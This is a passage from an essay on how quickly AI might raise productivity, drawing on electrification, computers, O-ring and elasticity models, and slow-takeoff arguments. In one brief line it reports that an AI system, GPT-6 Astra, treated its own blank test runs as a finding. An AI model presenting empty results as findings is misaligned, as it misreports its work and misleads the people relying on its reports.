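Engineers had been arguing for unit drive since the 1890s, but it was expensive. A motor that served a group of machines had to meet only their average demand, because they rarely all ran at full power at once. With unit drive, each machine had its own motor, which had to meet that machine's peak demand, so a factory needed five to seven times as much motor capacity.

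The machines didn't suit motors either, because toolmakers still built them with pulleys for belts. In 1904 an engineer complained that there would be no permanent progress until somebody designed the tool and the motor for each other. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1995), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, consider this typical, because a general-purpose technology makes its users' inventions more valuable but also depends on them. Lathe makers had little reason to redesign their lathes until customers had electricity, and customers had less reason to install electricity until they could buy the new lathes.

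Cheap electricity from power companies also came late. In 1909 factories bought the power for 36% of their motor capacity and generated the rest themselves. By 1919 they bought the power for 57% of it, after steam turbines and larger networks had lowered power companies' prices.

David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the slow start of electrification largely to old factories that still worked. Manufacturers would have lost money by scrapping them, so many changed their factory design only when they built a new plant. In 1962, one shoe factory in Maine still ran its machines from shafts turned by electric motors.

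David and Wright credit electricity with only part of the productivity surge of the 1920s. Total factor productivity in manufacturing, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined, grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, after three decades below 1%. But the First World War and then new laws had also ended mass immigration from Europe. Real industrial wages rose to 50–70% above their level of a decade earlier, and employers became choosier about whom they hired and kept workers for longer.

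Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of manufacturing industries, so the cause must have been something they shared. Electricity and expensive labour both fit, and they arrived together. The surge is therefore good evidence that redesigned factories could be far more productive, but we can't tell from it how much of the gain electricity would have produced if labour had been cheap.

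### Solow's paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." According to DeLong's *Productivity Growth in the 2000s* (2003), American output per hour grew by 2.8% a year from 1947 to 1973. David puts growth from 1988 to 1996 at only 0.83% a year.

Economists suggested that statisticians might be missing the gains, that people might have overrated computers, or that the gains might need more time. David preferred the last explanation. He notes that computers provided 0.56% of the services that American businesses got from their equipment in 1979 and 13.8% in 1990. By that measure, offices in the late 1980s had got about as far with computers as factories had with electricity in the first years of the 20th century, which would mean Solow was looking for the gains too early.

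Offices had also barely changed how they worked. Many firms used personal computers as terminals for their existing mainframe, much as factories had used early electric motors to turn their old shafts. Staff could produce better-looking letters, but somebody had to maintain templates, file servers and backups, and few firms checked whether a letter cost less than before. David thinks firms tended to start with whatever was easiest to organise.

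Productivity growth recovered in the mid-1990s. For about ten years, output per hour rose roughly twice as fast as it had since 1973, and many economists credited computers and the internet. According to an Effective Altruism Forum summary of *Heretical thoughts on AI*, an essay by the economist Eli Dourado, the revival was brief and arguably came from the opening of China's economy rather than digital technology. But China joined the World Trade Organization only at the end of 2001, so trade doesn't easily explain why growth picked up in the 1990s.

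Dourado's claim that the revival was short is better supported. It had faded by about 2005, just before smartphones spread. Computers are therefore good evidence that a useful technology can take decades to raise measured productivity, but weaker evidence than electricity that a long boom will follow.

### Spending that the statistics miss

A new technology usually needs complementary investment, meaning spending on the training, redesign, data and management that make it productive. For computers, this investment seems to have cost far more than the machines. In 2002 the economists Brynjolfsson, Hitt and Yang estimated that investors valued a large American firm at about $10 more for each extra dollar of computers it owned. Since the hardware accounted for only $1 of that, they inferred that it typically came with about $9 of other assets, such as better procedures and trained staff. The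 estimate is indirect, and some of the $9 may reflect well-run firms buying more computers.

Official statistics count a computer as an investment, but they treat most training and redesign as running costs. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, show that this makes productivity growth look too low at first and too high later. While a firm builds these uncounted assets, its staff spend time on work that doesn't appear as output. Later the assets raise output, but statisticians don't count them as inputs. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

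A simplified version of the correction needs four quantities. Let Y be the output that statisticians count in a year and X the inputs they count. Let I be the value of the uncounted assets that the firm builds that year, and S the value of the services it gets from the ones it already has. Then:

- measured productivity = Y / X
- corrected productivity = (Y + I) / (X + S)

The measured figure is too low whenever I/Y is larger than S/X, which is normal early on, and too high when it is smaller.

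Suppose an insurer spends $100 million a year on staff and equipment. In year 2 it starts to redesign its claims handling around new software, and its employees spend part of their time on training and on writing new procedures. The assets they build don't wear out during the five years, and their services each year are worth 10% of what the firm had built by the start of that year. In millions of dollars:

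| Year | Y | I | X | S | Measured productivity | Corrected productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 100 | 0 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 92 | 10 | 100 | 1 | 0.92 | 1.01 |
| 4 | 105 | 5 | 100 | 2 | 1.05 | 1.08 |
| 5 | 115 | 0 | 100 | 2.5 | 1.15 | 1.12 |

The insurer's actual productivity held steady in year 2 and then rose by 12%. An analyst using the measured figures would report that the software made the insurer 10% less productive in year 2, and that productivity then rose by 28% in three years.

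Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied their full method to the uncounted assets that go with computer hardware and software, and estimated that American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure. If they are right, some of the gains that Solow couldn't find did exist. But they had to estimate the value of assets that nobody records, so their result can't be precise to a tenth of a percentage point.

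The insurer's profits would dip along with its measured productivity, because its accountants also treat most of the redesign as a running cost. A firm that reports no profit from AI in 2026 could therefore be in year 2 of a successful project, or it could have bought an AI that can't do the work. To tell which, an economist would need to know how much staff time the firm is putting into redesign. If the firm is putting in hardly any, it isn't building up uncounted assets and has no later gain to wait for, unless a better AI arrives.

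A true drop-in remote worker would bring I close to zero. Firms' measured productivity would then rise as soon as the AI started work, without dipping first.

### Crawford's case for decades

In the Roots of Progress essay *Big tech transitions are slow*, Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, says AI may begin a new age of humanity, after the stone, agricultural and industrial ages. He thinks sustained growth of more than 10% a year is "not-crazy". But farming took thousands of years to spread and industry took centuries. Each transition was faster than the last, so he guesses that this one will take decades.

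This pattern is too imprecise to show whether the next transition will take years or decades. If farming took 5,000 years to spread and industry took 200, the second transition was 25 times faster, and another speed-up of the same size would mean the next one takes eight years. If they took 3,000 and 300 years, the same reasoning gives 30 years. Crawford's guess is reasonable, but so is one closer to Aschenbrenner's view.

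Steam power supports Crawford's argument better, because it spread slowly even where owners didn't have to redesign their factories. Thomas Newcomen built his first steam engine in 1712, but Devine's figures show that steam supplied only 52% of the power in American factories in 1869, with water supplying the rest. A steam engine turned the same kind of shafts as a waterwheel, so it was close to a drop-in replacement. But a mill beside a reliable river had little reason to start buying coal. Even a technology that is easy to install can spread slowly if the old method is cheap and good enough.

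### Scarce expertise

A firm that wants to reorganise around a new technology needs people who know how, and at first there are few of them. Hobler (2025), in *Worker Mobility and the Diffusion of Radical Technologies*, studied this in firms adopting predictive AI, the main kind adopted in the 2010s, before today's chatbots. Hobler used LinkedIn profiles to find employees whose job titles or descriptions mentioned AI, and counted a firm as an adopter from the year it first employed one. When firms adopted AI, their tendency to recruit from earlier adopters rather than from other firms rose by 15%. They mostly hired experienced people, which suggests they wanted practical know-how as well as technical skill.

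Hobler then fitted a model of the American labour market to these patterns. In the model, predictive AI takes about three years to reach 5% adoption and 12 years to reach 50%. Almost every firm would adopt the technology if it could find a worker with experience, and about 95% of adoption happens through outside hiring. In a version with European-style labour markets, where people change jobs less often, reaching 50% takes about 20 years.

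These figures probably don't apply to a product like ChatGPT. Under Hobler's definition, a firm that bought a finished AI tool and hired no specialist wouldn't count as an adopter, so hiring was bound to look important.

Suppliers can also provide the expertise. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend motors to manufacturers and to send engineers, free of charge, to install them properly. AI companies can do the same for big customers. A drop-in remote worker would go further by bringing the expertise with it. If an AI had learned how to reorganise claims handling at one insurer, its developer could sell that skill to every other insurer at once, as long as the first insurer's contract allowed it. But an AI that can't yet retain what it learns on the job can't pass on such experience, so for now Hobler's bottleneck remains wherever firms need more than a finished product.

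### Where AI differs from motors and computers

AI is easier to start using than electricity was. To electrify, a manufacturer needed motors, wiring and a power supply, and often a new building to get the full benefit. An insurer adopting AI already has the computers and the internet connection, as employers did when they sent their staff home in 2020, and it has no drive shafts to scrap. But it may have claims software from the 1990s that still works, and it could be as slow to replace that software as manufacturers were to replace their plants.

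AI is also improving much faster than electrical technology did. David had a good answer to critics who said the same about computers, because the prices of computing and electricity had fallen at similar rates. By one estimate, the price of computing services fell by 7.9% a year in 1987–93, and the price of electricity fell by 7% a year over the first half of the twentieth century. That answer won't work for AI, because the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months.

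However, rapid improvement can make redesign harder. David thought constant new software features kept office workers from getting fast at any routine. An insurer that rebuilds its claims process around a model released in March may find in September that the new model needs a different process or almost none.

Perhaps the most important difference is that AI, unlike an electric motor, can do some of the redesign. An AI agent can write procedures, update old software and prepare training material. If an insurer's reorganisation would take 10,000 hours of staff time and AI could do 80% of that work, staff would have 2,000 hours left to do.

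The remaining work may be the slowest part of the project. Managers still have to agree on whose department shrinks. If the insurer changes how it prices annual policies, it has to wait a year or more to learn whether the new prices were right, even if an AI calculated them quickly. Having the AI do the paperwork would shorten the project a lot, but by less than 80%.

Redesign was the slow part with both electricity and computers, which is a good reason to expect it to take time with AI, but we can't infer from two cases how long it will take. David himself warned against using them to predict the timing. He thought the close numerical matches between electrification and computerisation were probably coincidences, and that the path of a new technology depends on what firms and governments decide.

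### A new motor or a new factory

A firm can, by definition, add a drop-in remote worker without changing anything else, much as factories first used electric motors to turn their old shafts. Judging by those motors, a drop-in remote worker should be easy to adopt but bring only a modest gain.

Early electric motors saved factories little, mainly because power was a small expense. Devine estimates that driving the machinery made up roughly 5% of production costs, so even free power could have saved no more than that. Pay is a much larger expense. Dingel and Neiman estimate that jobs that can be done from home account for 46% of American wages, and pay and benefits make up roughly 60% of national income. An AI that did all those jobs for almost nothing would therefore save about 28% of national income, even if no one reorganized the work. That is a generous upper limit, since the jobs counted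 include teaching, but even a quarter of it, 7%, is a larger share than free power could have saved a factory.

Redesigning work around AI would bring further gains. Suppose an insurer investigates only claims above $10,000 because its handlers' time is expensive. Replacing the handlers with AI would let it investigate the same claims for less money, but rethinking the process could let it investigate every claim, or pay honest customers within minutes. It would have to find out which of these changes customers value and which encourage fraud, much as manufacturers had to learn how to use a factory without shafts.

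Aschenbrenner's sudden jump and David's long delay could therefore both happen. If a real drop-in remote worker arrives, firms could save on wages within a few years but still need decades to work out what else to do with it. The early savings might slow them down, because a firm that has already cut most of its wage bill has less reason to reorganise. Similarly, manufacturers who had found an easy way to turn their old shafts often kept them for years.

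## Why automating most of a job can yield little

If AI takes over 90% of a bookkeeper's work, someone still has to do the other 10%, and that 10% limits what the office gains. Economists call this a weak link, a step that limits total output because better performance elsewhere can't make up for it. Weak links are one reason capable AI might have small effects even in firms that adopt it willingly.

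### Within one job

If an AI takes over tasks that fill 36 of a bookkeeper's 40 weekly hours, the remaining work for her current clients takes four hours, so she can serve ten times as many clients in a 40-hour week. Making the AI faster or better at those same tasks can't raise that figure. If AI takes over a share f of the working time, output per person rises at most by a factor of 1/(1 − f), which is about 3.3 when f is 70%.

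Checking the AI's work reduces the gain. If checking takes up a share c of the original working time, the limit becomes 1/(1 − f + c):

| Share of working time AI takes over | No checking | Checking takes a quarter as long as the work did | Checking takes as long as the work did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 times the output | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 70% | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 10.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |

An office that has to check 90% of its work, even quickly, gains less than one that automates 70% and can trust the result.

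The table assumes that one check is enough, but an AI that often fails needs several attempts. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) calculate the average time a person spends on a step done with AI by dividing the time needed to prompt the AI and check one attempt by its chance of success. In one of their examples, a step takes 6 units of time by hand, while each AI attempt takes 3.5 units of the worker's time. If the AI succeeds 30% of the time, the worker spends 11.7 units on average, almost twice as long as doing the step herself. The AI would have to succeed 58% of the time to take her no longer than working by hand.

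A firm can save on checking by letting AI do several steps in a row and checking only the end result. For example, an AI could fetch the data, analyse it and draft a report, leaving an analyst to check only the report. The chance of getting every step right is the product of the chances for each step. In another example, an AI with success rates of 95%, 30% and 90% on three steps completes all of them correctly only about 26% of the time. The firm should still give it all three, which would take 15.6 units of staff time. If the firm instead chose between AI and staff separately for each step, based on which required less staff time, the total would be 35.4 units, mostly because the first step takes so long by hand.

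The order of the steps therefore matters. Demirer and colleagues describe a job with two steps that suit AI fairly well and two that don't. If the suitable steps are next to each other, one check covers both and AI saves about 13% of the staff time. If suitable and unsuitable steps alternate, the firm does best without AI. Demirer and colleagues also find, in data on real workflows, that AI does a smaller share of the steps when the suitable ones are scattered.

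Their model assumes that a reviewer can tell from the final result whether every earlier step was done correctly. In GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment for Epoch, the error was in a setting at an intermediate step, and the finished charts would have looked fine. A reviewer who has to open every intermediate file loses most of the saving.

### When errors multiply

In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger exploded because a rubber seal called an O-ring failed in the cold. The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, used the accident to name a model of production in which a mistake in any one task can ruin the product. In the simplest version, the chance of a good product is the product of the chances that each step succeeds:

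P = q<sub>1</sub> × q<sub>2</sub> × … × q<sub>n</sub>

If a careful employee gets each step of a ten-step job right 99% of the time, the whole job comes out right about 90% of the time. If an AI gets each step right 95% of the time, the whole job comes out right only about 60% of the time. The AI can look nearly as good as the employee on single steps and still spoil about four times as many jobs. Perfecting one of the ten steps would raise its success rate on the whole job only to 63%.

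Kremer's model assumes that a firm can't replace one highly skilled worker with several less skilled ones, as the encyclopedia entry *O-Ring Theory* explains. This assumption applies less to AI when its work is easy to check. If a quick test shows whether a program works, an AI with a 60% chance of success can try again after a failure, and it would fail three times in a row only about 6% of the time if its failures were unrelated. Retrying helps less with tax advice, because a mistake may not come to light until the client has acted on it.

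*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies Kremer's idea to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks and whose output is the product of their qualities. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, by the economist Alex Imas, explains the model step by step. In a two-task version, a bookkeeper spends half her time reconciling accounts and half advising clients, and the quality of each task is proportional to the time she spends on it. When an AI takes over the accounts, she has twice as long for advice, so the advice becomes twice as good. Her total output doubles if the AI reconciles accounts as well as she did, but stays the same if the AI is only half as good.

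Gans and Goldfarb call this the "focus" mechanism. Partial automation can raise a worker's pay this way, because the tasks she keeps become more valuable. But doubling the time spent on advice probably wouldn't double its quality, so the gain in a real office would be smaller.

Higher output per worker can also mean fewer workers. According to Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Amodei suggested in May 2026 that if AI automated 90% of a job, everyone would do the remaining 10%. Gans replies that this depends partly on demand. If ten bookkeepers each become ten times as productive and clients want no more bookkeeping than before, the office needs only one of them. All ten keep their jobs only if lower prices or better service bring in ten times as much work.

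Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* reports that the US government expects the number of accountants and auditors to grow by 5% through 2034, while the number of bookkeeping and accounting clerks falls by 6%. The essay argues that the projections differ because clerks mostly record transactions and reconcile ledgers, while accountants also apply tax law to particular clients, sign audits and bear legal responsibility.

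Many jobs contain at least one important task that remote AI can't do. Epoch AI had GPT-4o sort the tasks in the O*NET database, and the model classed 34% as possible to do remotely. But only about 13% of occupations had all five of their most important tasks classed as remote.

### Bank tellers and cash machines

Cash machines are the usual example of automation that took over a task without eliminating the job. The number of American bank tellers held steady and even rose slightly as the machines spread, according to the economist James Bessen's figures in Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015).

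ATMs let the average urban bank branch go from 20 tellers to 13 between 1988 and 2004, according to Finch Capital's *Innovative technology is displacing workers to new jobs*. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the number in urban areas rose by 43%. Together, those figures imply that the total number of urban tellers fell by only about 7%.

Customers still needed tellers for other tasks, especially deposits. At JPMorgan Chase, tellers handled 90% of deposits in 2007. By 2014 tellers handled 42%, machines 48% and phones 10%, according to Business Insider's *Bye bye, bank tellers*. A deposit cost the bank 65 cents with a teller, 8 cents at a machine and 3 cents by phone.

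The number of US bank branches peaked at more than 90,000 around 2010 and has since fallen by roughly 20,000, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. The Ford School's *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)* attributes the decline largely to digital banking and adds that the government expects the number of tellers to shrink over the next decade.

Bank tellers are an example of automation sparing jobs only if the account stops in about 2010. Cash machines made branches cheaper to run, which encouraged banks to open more, but phones later gave customers less reason to visit them. Even so, it took more than ten years for about a fifth of the branches to close, probably because customers changed their habits at different times.

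### Unlimited remote workers in a physical economy

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) points out that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times more productive. A person still has to decide which matrix to invert, even though a computer can invert it almost instantly.

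Matthew Barnett's forecast for Epoch AI of the gains from automating remote work uses a constant-elasticity production function, a standard equation for combining two kinds of labour:

Y = A[αR<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − α)N<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

Y is output, R is remote labour, N is in-person labour, A is the general level of technology, and α is the weight of remote work. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one kind of labour can replace the other. If σ is below 1, in-person work limits the gain from even unlimited remote labour, but if σ is above 1, the gain has no limit.

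For example, if R, N and A start at 1 and remote work has a weight of one third, an elasticity of 0.5 gives ρ = −1 and Y = 1/(1/(3R) + 2/3). As R grows while N and A stay fixed, 1/(3R) shrinks towards zero and output approaches 1.5, a gain of only 50%. With an elasticity of 2, ten times as much remote labour gives (√10/3 + 2/3)<sup>2</sup>, or almost three times the output.

| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the remote labour | With 100 times | With unlimited remote labour |
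|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.43 | 1.49 | 1.50 |
| 0.75 | 1.80 | 2.48 | 3.38 |
| 2 | 2.96 | 16 | No limit |

A 50% gain is small only compared with the gain from an unlimited supply of workers. An economy growing at 2% a year takes about 20 years to grow that much.

Farming and textiles show why economists disagree about the right elasticity. American farms became vastly more productive, but people wanted only so much food, and farming is now just 1–2% of the economy. By contrast, when machines made cloth cheap during Britain's Industrial Revolution, the textile industry's share of the economy grew. Barnett expects remote work to resemble textiles. He cites the 2020 shift to home working and a review of 682 estimates of the elasticity between skilled and unskilled labour, most of which fall between 1 and 3. He considers an elasticity of 10 more realistic than 0.5,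 which leads to his estimate of a tenfold larger economy.

In Barnett's pessimistic case, with an elasticity of 0.5, output still roughly doubles. He assumes that half of the remote workers whom AI displaces move into in-person jobs. This increases in-person labour by about a quarter, which raises the limit from 1.5 to almost 1.9.

The tenfold forecast rests on weaker evidence. The jobs that moved home in 2020 were the easiest to move, so they show little about the rest. Estimates based on modest workforce changes may also fail when remote labour grows a hundredfold or more. An accounting firm could use far more remote labour than it does now, but a bricklaying firm couldn't. Once accounting costs almost nothing, making it even cheaper hardly helps, and growth depends on laying bricks. The elasticity could therefore start high and fall below 1 as AI spreads.

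Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3. If AI supplies unlimited amounts of work that now makes up a share s of the economy, output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − s))<sup>σ/(1 − σ)</sup>. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by less than 1%. Unlimited cognitive labour, which they put at a third of the economy, would raise it by about 19%.

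Their case for weak links is partly historical. They estimate that most productivity growth in American businesses since 1950 came from giving machines new tasks. If businesses had kept improving the machines they already used but automated no further tasks, at least 87% of the growth up to 2023 would not have happened. But they had ChatGPT estimate how many tasks businesses automated in each period, a measurement they call "heroic".

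Forecasts that account for weak links still vary widely. Jones and Tonetti find that growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation. If machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In that scenario, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor cites 13% in 2040 as Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario but expects at least 30%, mainly because of automation arriving sooner than Jones assumes.

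Jones also co-wrote *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) for Anthropic's research institute. In its scenarios, which use an elasticity of 0.5, the American economy is 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% larger in 2030 than it would be without AI, depending on how quickly AI improves and spreads. In the 32% scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and the economy is then growing by 15% a year. The paper attaches no probabilities to the scenarios, but they show that the economy can grow very fast for a few years despite weak links, while there are still many tasks to automate.

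### When the last step falls

If a few remaining steps hold everything back, removing them should bring a large gain. In Jones and Tonetti's formula with an elasticity of 0.3, unlimited automation multiplies output by only 1.35 if it covers half the economy, by 2.7 if it covers 90%, and by 7.2 if it covers 99%. If it covers everything, output has no limit. Restrepo (2025) similarly concludes that with AGI, once computers can do all the work that growth depends on, output rises with computing power, even if people keep some jobs that growth doesn't need.

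A firm's incentives could make the change more abrupt. Imas imagines that automating one of a worker's tasks costs $10 million. If she still has 19 other tasks, the firm has to keep paying her, so the investment may not be worthwhile. If it is her last task, the firm saves her whole salary. A reader commenting on the essay concludes that firms may wait until AI can do nearly everything and then replace the job all at once, with workers becoming more and more valuable until then.

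This supports Aschenbrenner's prediction of a "sonic boom", but only where partial automation has saved little. If an insurer automates 90% of the work of its 1,000 claims handlers and the results need little checking, it can process the same number of claims with about 100 handlers. Automating the remaining 10% then saves only those 100 salaries. It saves much more if checking had used up the earlier savings, or in a small office that can't easily employ a bookkeeper for a tenth of the usual hours.

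A drop-in remote worker also removes the last weak link only in remote jobs. In-person work such as nursing and bricklaying would still limit total output. If the elasticity of substitution between remote and other work were 0.5, and no workers moved between the two, output could rise to only 1.5 times its current level until robots improved. Weak links are therefore better evidence for sudden change in particular occupations than for a boom in national output. Even within an occupation, employers may reach the last step years apart, as banks' customers did.

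### Tyler Cowen's case for a slow take-off

In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen is optimistic about AI's abilities but guesses that it will raise annual economic growth by only half a percentage point.

Cowen begins with the "cost disease", the tendency of industries with slow productivity growth to take up a larger share of the economy over time. Much of American spending already goes to inefficient sectors that the government runs or subsidises, and he expects them to adopt AI slowly and use it badly. As AI makes other industries more productive, overall growth depends more on these slow ones.

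He also expects people to become the bottleneck. If AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, patients won't get ten times as many drugs unless regulators approve them faster. When people and AI work together, the people will soon be the weakest members of the team. A smarter model would then add little, because the people couldn't make use of the extra intelligence.

Kremer's model suggests a reply to Cowen's argument. In the model, firms put their most skilled workers together because one careless colleague would waste the others' skill. If people waste an AI's ability, firms have a reason to build teams made up only of AIs. Cowen's argument is strongest where the law requires a person, as with a lawyer's signature, and weaker in ordinary bookkeeping.

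Cowen also argues that people aren't smart enough to notice directly how much better one advanced model is than another. But the evaluators for the Remote Labor Index saw only finished work, and they accepted far more of it from newer models. A client can see that the stone in a ring is secure without understanding how an AI designed the ring.

Drug approval is harder to speed up. AI could pick better drug candidates, so that more trials succeed, but a trial that follows patients for three years still takes three years.

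Cowen also cites as evidence that growth has rarely been far from 2% a year. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), drawing on Jones's work, reports that income per person in the United States has grown at about that rate since 1870, through electrification, antibiotics and the internet. Jones accepts this record but still thinks it "distinctly possible" that AI will speed up growth. None of the earlier technologies could do every task that people do, so the record may be a poor guide to the effects of a technology that can.

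An extra half point of growth a year would make the economy about 16% larger after 30 years, close to the 19% that Jones and Tonetti's formula gives for automating all cognitive labour. Cowen's forecast could therefore be right even if AI eventually took over every remote job, provided this took about 30 years and the elasticity was as low as 0.3. If automation took five years instead, the same 19% gain would add about 3.5 points a year to growth.

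## Obstacles that remain when AI can do the work

Narayanan and Kapoor expect economic change from AI to take roughly thirty years in their April 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*. Most of the obstacles they describe lie outside the AI. A drop-in remote worker would remove some of them, but a firm would still have to deal with permissions, liability and its own staff.

### The normal-technology argument

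Narayanan and Kapoor class AI as a "normal" technology along with electricity and the internet, so they don't mean that it is minor. They object to treating AI as a separate species that will decide its own future.

Their argument follows a new capability through four stages. Narayanan and Kapoor give each stage an example, a way to measure it and something that slows it down:

| Stage | Example | Measure | What slows it down |
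|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Product development | An AI code editor | Trials of whether professionals work better with it | Unreliability, and the last stretch of work before a product is useful |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning to use it, and safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

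The limit on invention matters least to Narayanan and Kapoor. AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades, and the two suspect that the field is again crowding around a few ideas. AI methods have advanced very quickly since they wrote that, but the rest of their argument doesn't depend on this limit.

They illustrate the limit on product development by comparing chess with driving. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after only a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop: better software let developers test in more realistic conditions and collect better data. But this took more than two decades, because developers could expand their tests only as fast as safety allowed. Suppose a developer may double its fleet after every six months without a serious crash. Growing from 10 cars to about 10,000 takes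 ten doublings, or five years, even if the developer can train a new model overnight.

Office mistakes cost money, though they are rarely as dangerous as car crashes. In February 2026, Narayanan, Kapoor and four colleagues reported that AI agents had become much more accurate over 18 months but only modestly more reliable. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they repeated it under identical conditions. They also did substantially worse when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing the meaning. On one benchmark, most models were no better than chance at telling their correct answers from their wrong ones.

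The researchers think an AI working alone on high-stakes tasks has to be right 99.9% to 99.999% of the time before reliability stops being a concern. If a bookkeeping AI makes 10,000 entries a month, 99% accuracy means 100 wrong entries a month, 99.9% means 10, and 99.999% means about one a year.

They also acknowledge that they could be wrong, since agents would reach 100% reliability in about three years if progress continued in a straight line. They doubt it will, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be as hard as going from 90% to 99%. Today's models are much stronger than the ones they tested, so the individual scores are probably out of date. But in October, GPT-6 Astra made the kind of mistake they describe when it treated its own blank test runs as a finding.

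### Where errors cost the most

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes do the most harm. They once compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave or what will happen to them, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most of these systems used simple statistical methods that are decades old, and none used transformers, the design behind large language models. The two researchers think safety is a major reason, because complex models are hard to test in every situation that might arise.

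Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows how a company's own tests can mislead. The tool seemed highly accurate in Epic's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its accuracy in the tests came partly from diagnoses doctors had already made.

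The sepsis case is better evidence than the list of 50 uses. When there is little data, a simple method can predict almost as well as a complicated one, so an agency that kept its old method may have lost very little. A firm that could hand a whole job to an AI would lose far more by waiting.

### Why they expect decades

Product development and adoption depend on each other, because developers learn what to fix from early users, and people use a product more once it works better. Narayanan and Kapoor think this process happens industry by industry and that privacy slows it further, since a hospital may be unwilling or legally unable to share its records with an AI company. Electricity, computers and the internet all took decades to go through this process.

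The explainer in Second Thoughts says that, as a result, each round of AI progress has to wait until people have widely adopted the previous one. It also reports the counterargument that an AI which becomes extremely good at programming may pick up general skills, such as planning, that let it improve at other work without much feedback.

The four stages explain why there should be a delay, but they are as consistent with a delay of five years as with one of thirty. The estimate of "decades" therefore depends on the comparison with earlier technologies, which may be a poor guide to an AI that can adapt to the firm.

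Narayanan and Kapoor don't think AI will become a drop-in remote worker. In May 2025 they wrote that they were "extremely skeptical" that AI agents would let firms skip careful evaluation and integration. They expect AI's effects to come through "millions of boring little business process adaptations and policy tweaks".

### What they have added since

In their September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor give another reason to expect small early gains. Earlier software has already sped up much of the work that AI is good at, so the remaining bottlenecks are often due to regulation or other outside constraints. They point to air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology despite the clear drawbacks of not modernising it.

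Narayanan and Kapoor also changed their minds about why AI seems to be spreading so fast. At first they put this impression down to bias, since people always feel that the change they are living through is unusually large. They now think it has a real cause. People who wanted the internet in the 1990s often waited years for computers to become affordable, and by then they had practised at work or at a friend's house. New AI features reach everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor think this speeds up diffusion only slightly.

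By May 2026 they accepted that agents could work on certain kinds of task for very long periods without getting stuck, but this didn't change their conclusion about jobs.

One of their predictions already looks doubtful. When *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely rapid AI progress, asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they said it would be much like 2025. For mathematicians and for programmers at AI companies, 2026 already looks very different. Their view of employment as a whole has held up better, even among critics. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, grants that they are probably "closer to right than wrong" about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, but objects that AI may still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did.

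### Which obstacles would disappear

Suppose an AI could do everything a human bookkeeper does at a computer, including learning on the job. That would remove some of the obstacles to using it but not others:

| Obstacle | Would the AI avoid it? | What happens in the bookkeeping office |
|---|---|---|
| Learning new software | Yes | Staff send it messages, as they would a colleague |
| Unwritten knowledge | Partly | It can ask questions, but someone has to answer them |
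| Permissions and security | Largely no | The owner has to decide whether it may move money |
| Liability and licensing | No | It can't hold a licence or pay for its mistakes |
| Regulation | No | Rules on clients' data still apply |
| Managers' attention | Largely no | Someone has to set priorities and approve exceptions |
| Staff resistance | No | The other bookkeepers may not want to help it |

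Learning new software can be hard even for experts. In December 2024, ChatGPT had two ways to run Python code, with intricate, undocumented rules about what each could do. Simon Willison, who had more than 20 years of experience with Python, wrote that he could "just about understand" the rules. An AI that worked like a colleague would deal with such rules itself, so a user could ask for a chart without knowing them.

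The need for unwritten knowledge is harder to avoid. OpenAI engineers have worked with the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, on AI that gives each farm its own advice about applying pesticides. A better AI could interview the farmers itself, but they would still have to find time to talk to it, and they might not think to mention the corner of a field that always floods.

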